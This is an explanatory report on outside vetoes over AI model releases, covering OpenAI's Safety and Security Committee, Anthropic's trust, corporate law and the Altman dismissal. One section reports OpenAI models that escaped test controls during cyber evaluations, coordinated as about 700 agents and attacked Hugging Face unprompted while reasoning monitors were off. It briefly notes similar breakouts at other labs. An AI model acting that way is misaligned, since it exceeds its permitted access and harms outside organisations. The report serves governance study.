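# Outside vetoes over AI releases: who can stop an AI developer, and what resource co-management can teach

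## What is a shared veto over an AI release, and what makes it binding?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee of part-time directors that can halt the release of a new AI model. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) described it, and its power extends to models allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

This is an example of a shared veto, an arrangement in which a developer cannot take a given step without the agreement of a body it does not fully control. The step is usually release, which means making a model available to people outside the company. A veto over release may not cover internal use, meaning use by the company's own staff. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a less direct check, in which a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. These arrangements are only a few years old, whereas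 outside parties have held binding powers over land, forests and fisheries for decades through co-management, in which a government shares decisions about a natural resource with the people who use it or hold rights in it.

Whether a shared veto binds an AI developer depends partly on company law and partly on what the developer would lose by bypassing it.

### The company law behind a veto

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do, and it can delegate many of its powers to a committee of directors. Shareholders elect the board, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause.

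A company's charter can change who votes on what. It may divide the shares into classes and let one class elect some of the directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes share classes whose voting power doesn't match their claim on the company's value. Class A shares, the ones on offer, carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same claim on the company's value as Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them. The trust's Class T stock has no claim on the company's value, but it elects the majority of the board.

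Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* lists two, loyalty and care, and directors owe both to the corporation and its stockholders. A director whom an outside body picks owes the same duties as the rest of the board, so that director is not the body's delegate and may in good conscience vote for a release the body dislikes.

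Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. This status gives directors legal cover to hold a model back, but it hardly forces them to. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to serve. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public whom a model has harmed cannot. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

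At OpenAI, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. OpenAI agreed that on safety and security questions its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. State attorneys general can hold a nonprofit to its purpose. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But Frazier (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account.

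### Four kinds of power

An **approval right** lets its holder block a specific action by withholding consent. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers*, a Delaware company can grant one by contract, promising a stockholder to get a particular person's or body's consent before taking certain actions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI calls for the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company to enter a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

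A contract that grants a veto cannot contradict the company's charter. If the company breaks the contract, the remedy is often compensation, which does not bring back a model that millions of people are already using. A veto right written into the charter or attached to a class of shares is usually stronger, because a court is more likely to enforce the right itself than to award compensation for the breach.

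A **power to delay** holds a release back for a time, or until the developer meets a condition. According to OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is close to a veto if the committee decides when the concerns are resolved, but if management decides, it only delays the release by a few weeks.

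**Appointment power** is the power to choose or remove directors, and it affects a release only through what those directors do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, but to shape the leadership's incentives. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) found that, under the share filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the directors want to release a model and the trustees do not, the trustees can replace directors, but the model may be released before the new directors take their seats.

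**Advisory power** is a right to be heard before a decision, with no power to stop it. Advisers can put pressure on the company by publishing their objection or resigning, and employees may take their side. But the company can still go ahead.

Research on AI ethics boards identifies five choices in designing one: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources and way of making decisions. The last includes whether the board's decisions bind the company, which is the choice companies have most reason to resist. The other four affect whether the board ever uses a binding power. A board outside the company is more independent than an internal one, which management can dissolve, but it sees less of what happens inside. A board that depends on the company for each year's budget has a reason to go along with it.

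Voting rules can determine whether a committee stops a release. By default, a majority of a Delaware board committee's members makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Suppose all four members of a committee attend and split two to two. The tie blocks the release if the company needs the committee's approval, but lets it through if the committee has to vote for a halt.

### When a veto holds

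A body with a binding power to refuse can still fail to stop a dangerous release. It may not learn of the decision in time, it may be unwilling to refuse, or the developer may find that it loses less by overriding the refusal than by obeying it.

Part-time members depend on what the company tells them. Rights to information help, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both granted some. Anthropic's charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But someone has to read the material and know what is missing from it. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had its own staff.

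Willingness to refuse a release is harder to write into a contract. Refusing means telling colleagues that months of work must wait, perhaps on evidence that is only suggestive. Refusing is harder still for people who are also responsible for the company's success. In September 2026, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the board of the for-profit company.

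The probabilities of these two conditions multiply. To use invented numbers, if the committee hears of 80 percent of dangerous releases in time and refuses 70 percent of those, it refuses 56 percent of all dangerous releases. Others may then try to override those refusals.

The last condition is a matter of cost. Let *G* be what the developer gains by going ahead despite a refusal, *L* the loss it suffers if the override goes badly, and *p* the probability that it does. Against a developer that weighs only money, the veto holds when

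*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose delay would cost the developer $2 billion, and overriding the veto risks a $5 billion loss from damages, departing staff and lost customers.

- With a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion. Overriding saves $2 billion and costs $1 billion on average, so the developer overrides and the veto fails. The probability might be this low if the contract is secret and nobody who could sue knows of the refusal.
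- With a probability of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × $5 billion = $3 billion. Overriding now leaves the developer $1 billion worse off on average, and the veto holds. An attorney general who hears of every refusal and has shown a readiness to sue could make that difference.

The chance that somebody enforces the veto differs between the two cases, even if the wording is identical. The break-even probability of enforcement is *G*/*L*, which is 0.4 here.

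A veto with a fixed penalty is weakest against the most valuable models, which may well be the most capable and the most dangerous. In the same example, if the model is more valuable and delay costs $4 billion, the break-even probability rises to 0.8, and the veto that held at 0.6 now fails. If delay costs more than $5 billion, no probability is high enough. Such a veto needs a penalty that grows with the value of the release, or a court order that takes the choice away from the developer.

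Many directors will obey a binding refusal because it is binding, without calculating whether defying it would benefit the company. But the executives who push for a release may not bear the loss if it goes wrong. The inequality is best read as a test of how much pressure an arrangement can withstand.

### Ways round a veto, and reasons to take them

An override is any way of getting around a veto. The crudest is to ignore the refusal, but a developer can also replace the person who refuses, change the rules, or move the activity somewhere the veto does not apply.

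Anyone who can appoint and dismiss the holder of a veto can replace them, and so can anyone able to outvote the people with that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's founders, acting together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

Changing the rules takes longer and leaves a written record. The California Attorney General obtained some protection against such changes at OpenAI. The for-profit company needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval before it creates new shares that vote for directors, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to any material cut in its own rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but no right to refuse. A company can also change the rules less visibly by reinterpreting them. OpenAI has not published what it counts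 as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

The easiest way around a veto may be to move the activity to where the veto doesn't apply, because nobody has to defy it. A company that cannot release a model can keep using it internally, where it may still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Halting a release would not have prevented that. The activity could also move to a partner with its own access to the model. The committee's remit covers OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, so it might not cover that partner.

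Competition is the most obvious reason a developer would go to this trouble, since a delay that does little harm in a quiet market can lose a company its lead when rivals are close. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI. He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it must pay whether or not a model is on sale.

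Investors add to the pressure. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) see a built-in conflict at both companies, because they raise money from people who want profit and then let self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much of it to give up.

Taking votes away from investors does not remove the profit motive, because staff have it too. In 2025 the Harvard Law Review chapter *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argued that "superstakeholders", people with large stakes in a company's future profits, will push OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit however tightly the companies constrain their shareholders. The argument is plausible for employees paid largely in shares, and at Anthropic those employees also hold part of the power to overrule the trust. It is less clear for the founders, because *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows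 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock.

Amazon and Google hold nonvoting Class N shares in Anthropic, but a large business partner can still put pressure on a developer through its contracts.

The company arrangements give quite different kinds of power, and only one applies directly to the release of a model.

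| Body | Kind of power | What it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Approval right and power to delay | Model releases and the safeguards they need |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appointment power | All directors of OpenAI's for-profit company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointment power | A majority of Anthropic's directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings, but none on models | Content on Facebook and Instagram |
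| Google's external AI council (2019) | Advisory power | Google's approach to AI |
| Ethics board of Axon, the maker of Tasers (until 2022) | Advisory power | Axon's policing products |

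## What happened when OpenAI's early outside checks were tested?

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, two other bodies could check its management: a review board it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the joint board in 2022. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days.

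### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required such a review. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, describes these processes. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Their staff prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The file could include results from outside evaluators and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Several models went through this review, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products.

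Microsoft did not name the board's members in that paper or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. It described a "review", but later accounts from inside OpenAI mention approvals, so it is unclear whether the board had a formal right of approval. The board was also not independent of commercial interests, since both companies stood to earn money from the models it reviewed.

The clearest test of the joint board came in India. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 there on Bing users in 2022 without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. The article summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

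Some signs of a test were public at the time. Fortune (2023) found a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. A Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had apparently told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and they don't prove which model produced them. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true, but Microsoft could still have switched to GPT-4 two years later.

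In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said some staff suspected Microsoft of putting an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this, but the company later confirmed the India test, according to Madhyamam.

OpenAI seems to have objected to more than the India test. Lokmat Times (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

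Microsoft had its own access to the model, so it could offer GPT-4 to users without OpenAI releasing anything. No penalty for bypassing the board appears in these accounts. If there was none, the loss *L* from an override was zero, and a company that weighed only money would have gone ahead for any gain.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the India test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The summary also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later found out that it had approved only one. The summary gives no reply from Altman or OpenAI on this point.

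Another episode came out in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival AI company, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* identifies the body as the deployment safety board.

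The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers accused Altman of releasing it without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. Murati now runs an OpenAI competitor, so she is not a neutral witness, but she was under oath and describing a conversation she took part in.

In late 2023 Microsoft still described the joint board as a working body and said it expected the board's process "to evolve over time". Neither company appears to have announced what happened to it.

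### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors had clear legal authority over the chief executive. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and a nonprofit has no owners who could vote its directors out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, at $1,500 an hour. According to the Mendocino Voice, he told the jury that a nonprofit board has a particularly important duty to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that it may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

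Altman himself sat on the board, and so did its chairman, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The other four directors, whom Fortune (2023) listed, were

- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center.

On November 16, 2023, these four voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Their public reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman but planned to keep him on staff.

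Testimony at the trial added some detail to that sentence. McCauley testified that the directors' concerns included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*.

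Earlier accounts describe two more disputes. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it. He had also clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticized OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Altman then met directors one by one about replacing her, and that when they discussed these meetings with each other, they found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. He reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

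The directors lost control almost immediately. Brockman left, and three senior scientists resigned. Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. On the third day the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it offered jobs to OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

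The directors gave in and reinstated Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board when Altman and Brockman came back, although Sutskever initially stayed at the company. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the company also announced three new directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who joined after the reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

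### Why the dismissal did not hold

McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018, she believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". In a narrow sense it was, because no investor could outvote the directors. But the structure did nothing to keep the staff from leaving. Microsoft could employ them, it already used GPT-4 in its own products, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers. If they had moved, much of the work could have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, and the directors would have kept legal control of an organization with almost no staff.

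Once that threat was credible, it became self-reinforcing. Even an employee who agreed with the directors had reason to sign the letter if everyone else was about to leave, because their shares would then be worth little and Microsoft was offering jobs. Murati's testimony partly supports this. According to Particle.news, she backed Altman's return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, which does not imply confidence in him. She also testified that staff, not Microsoft, had organized the letter, according to another Particle.news summary of the trial. If so, Microsoft's part was to offer the signatories jobs.

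The directors made this worse by explaining so little. They had specific complaints, including the GPT-4 approvals and the undisclosed India test, but gave the staff one sentence about candor. Meanwhile, McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources. Murati and Sutskever had both been documenting Altman's conduct, and Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Most employees had to choose a side without the evidence that jurors heard in 2026.

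The directors also had little plan for the response. Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the directors had not secured Microsoft's support, and the executive they put in charge soon demanded that they justify themselves. During the days of his dismissal, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad", she replied, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that the directors feared Altman's power, which might explain why they moved so suddenly, but their secrecy also left them with few allies once the news was out.

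A veto over a release would not necessarily fail in the same way, because the directors tried to remove the chief executive rather than stop a particular model. Far fewer staff would probably quit over a two-month delay to a model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, which could look to them like the end of the company. But directors who cannot enforce a dismissal have a weaker threat against a chief executive who ignores their veto.

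### The case against the directors

Some people thought the directors deserved to lose. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Khosla blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk" for holding back a technology that could expand human potential. On this view, the staff and Microsoft corrected a bad decision that no formal procedure could have reversed, because nobody had the right to overrule the directors.

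That view has a fair amount of support. The overwhelming majority of the people who worked with Altman every day asked for him back, including two of those who had gathered the evidence against him. Altman considered the arguments that led up to his dismissal a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

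Khosla's diagnosis is weaker than his conclusion, because the directors complained about Altman's lack of candor and did not claim that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe. Khosla was also an investor in OpenAI, and many of the employees who signed the letter had a financial stake in the company. Their support for Altman therefore partly reflected their own interests, whereas the directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission.

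The candor complaint also matters more at OpenAI than it would at an ordinary company, because AI safety is a core part of its mission. Musk's lawyers asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled colleagues about it. Schizer answered that a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors. The sworn testimony of Toner, McCauley and Murati makes it considerably more likely that he did, but it does little to justify how the directors removed him.

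### The expert panel on artificial general intelligence

In October 2025, alongside OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on another outside check. An "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the agreement's successive wordings, quotes these terms.

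The panel was meant to settle a commercial question and had no say over whether OpenAI released the system. It mainly protected Microsoft, which could otherwise have lost valuable rights on OpenAI's word alone.

The clause appears to be gone. OpenAI and Microsoft said on February 27, 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is now non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, now up to a cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes to mean that the AGI condition has been dropped. If so, the panel has no obvious task left.

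The panel had lasted six months on paper. It existed only in a contract between the two companies, so they could agree to drop it once both preferred different terms.

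## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a release?

The Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to stop a release, and it has delayed models at least twice. But no public account describes it refusing a release that management was determined to make. OpenAI's most serious safety failure of 2026 happened during internal testing, when the committee had no release to stop.

The committee's powers are more secure than those of the expert panel on AGI were. OpenAI accepted them in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. OpenAI can end its agreement with California only if that state's attorney general consents in writing.

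### From Altman's committee to a legal commitment

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six months after its directors tried and failed to dismiss Altman. Altman led it with directors D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. The committee's task was to make recommendations to the board.

The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and in September 2024 the board adopted its recommendations, which included making the committee independent. Altman was no longer a member by then, according to The Verge. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major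 models, and the committee would approve the framework OpenAI used to decide whether a model was fit to launch.

The board set out the committee's full powers in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. At that stage, the board could presumably have changed those powers at any time.

Three months later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) recounts that the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable programs in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control and obtained 20 concessions before letting a revised plan go ahead. The Delaware Department of Justice described the committee as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

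### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the for-profit company's directors comes from special Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting shares of the same name. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain points out that stockholders have less power. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements.

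On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, and this rule also covers every decision that committee members make in that role. A director who voted to release a risky model because the company needs the revenue would break the rule, but it will be hard to enforce because directors can nearly always give a reason that relates to the mission. For instance, they might argue that holding back a fairly safe model would leave the market to a rival's more dangerous one.

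The committee's approval right may reach further than its power to halt a release, because the California Attorney General's agreement ties that right to the oversight of both "model development and deployment". On a plain reading, the committee could refuse permission for a dangerous test or training run. But the agreement also requires the right to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not disclosed what that practice was.

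The attorneys general can learn more than the public can. OpenAI must promptly give California the contract that creates the approval right and any material amendments to it. The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. Senior executives must be available to meet the California Attorney General every quarter. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the agreement.

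These terms make it more likely that an official would notice and challenge an attempt to weaken the committee. But no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report when the committee refuses a release or when management ignores a refusal. An attorney general would need to know about those events to enforce the veto.

The agreement protects the committee's authority better than its membership. The chair is barred from the for-profit company's board, but nothing guarantees that Kolter will stay in the post, and the attorney general has no say over who joins the committee. The Foundation's board can presumably replace a member who refuses releases too often, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company that wants to release the model.

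### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about the committee's record on May 12, 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and some of those requests had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

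This is much better evidence than any available for the joint board with Microsoft. It also partly counters a claim by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that OpenAI normally doesn't release a model until the committee has finished reviewing it. If so, the committee can delay a release by declining to finish its review until it gets the data it wants.

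But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The two formal requests may date from before the restructuring. "Requested" is an odd word for a body that can withhold its approval, and it doesn't tell us whether the members ever voted to refuse.

The absence of pushback is hard to interpret. Management may accept the committee's judgment even when this hurts the business, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept, such as an extra week to finish some tests. In the second case, *G*, the gain from overriding the committee in the earlier inequality, would have been small, and even a weak veto would have held. A refusal that made OpenAI lose its lead over a competitor would be a much harder test, and there is no public sign that one has happened.

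### The Hugging Face incident

The committee faced a different kind of test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then those of Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

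About 700 agents, meaning copies of the models working on tasks by themselves, took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand what this meant.
- On June 27, the staff who were investigating suspicious activity linked it to the cyber tests. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
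- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed the tests on July 7.
- On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed that someone had attacked it. OpenAI had not realized for about a week that its own models were responsible.
- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

Stopping the tests on June 27, or not resuming them on July 7, would probably have prevented the attack. Either would have been a safety decision in the ordinary sense. If the approval right covers development as well as release, the committee may have had the legal power to keep the tests stopped.

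However, the committee could use that power only if it knew about the problem, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anybody told it. The committee's known sources of information were poorly suited to revealing an incident like this one. Company leaders brief it on major releases. Kolter, as chair, may attend the for-profit company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive, but this access helps only if staff report the problem to those directors. In June the staff closest to the problem thought that the tests could continue, so they had little reason to alert anyone at board level. OpenAI also had automated monitors that could read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests.

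The committee therefore seems to have lacked information more than authority. The same could easily happen elsewhere, since models at Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious of these.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day. The committee's role in the decisions before the attack remains unknown.

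### Who decided the pauses?

OpenAI then held back its own work several times. On August 7 it announced that it would slow the release of Astra, a powerful new model, because of its cyber capabilities. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its AI training, its first such pause for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the company had determined that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

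A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Days before the pause, OpenAI had disclosed six more safety incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported for Axios in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

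During this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

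The committee has the power to make this kind of decision, but Beaumont's report does not mention the committee. The public explanations for the other delays also point to company policy and staff concerns.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can make such a decision without a committee vote. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee may have discussed every one of these delays, or it may have heard about them afterward.

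A veto can also work without being used, because managers who expect the committee to refuse a model may hold it back themselves to avoid the argument. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a delay that management chose for its own reasons or made under political pressure. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. A delay does less harm to a company's competitive position when rivals are slowing down too, so management's caution that month doesn't prove that it would accept a refusal in a closer race.

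Records made at the time of the committee's decisions would help distinguish these explanations. In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require such records for important matters, including releases.

The committee is also partly responsible for the rules OpenAI was following, because the 2024 reforms gave it the job of approving the safety framework. OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it promised another update before any model reached the critical level. OpenAI classified Astra as critical without making that update, as Not For Private Gain noted. It therefore had to work out some of the safeguards when it already had the dangerous model. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

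In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The critics call it a watered-down version, partly because it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. OpenAI says in the new framework that the two documents work together and that it will keep using the older one where its practices go beyond the law. But internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began, still falls mostly under a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

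The changes OpenAI described in November deal with internal use more directly. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The committee can prevent internal use if it has the power to block a model at the first review. If management alone conducts that review, the committee still depends on management to tell it when something goes wrong.

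### Is the committee independent and well equipped?

The fullest critique of the committee came in September 2026 from lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who publish as Not For Private Gain. They had opposed the restructuring but credit the committee with the delays Kolter described. Besides the overlapping boards and the apparent lack of staff, their main complaint is that outsiders cannot see the contract or the definitions that the committee's powers depend on.

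Some directors who sit on both boards also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company Quora, for instance, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details on how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

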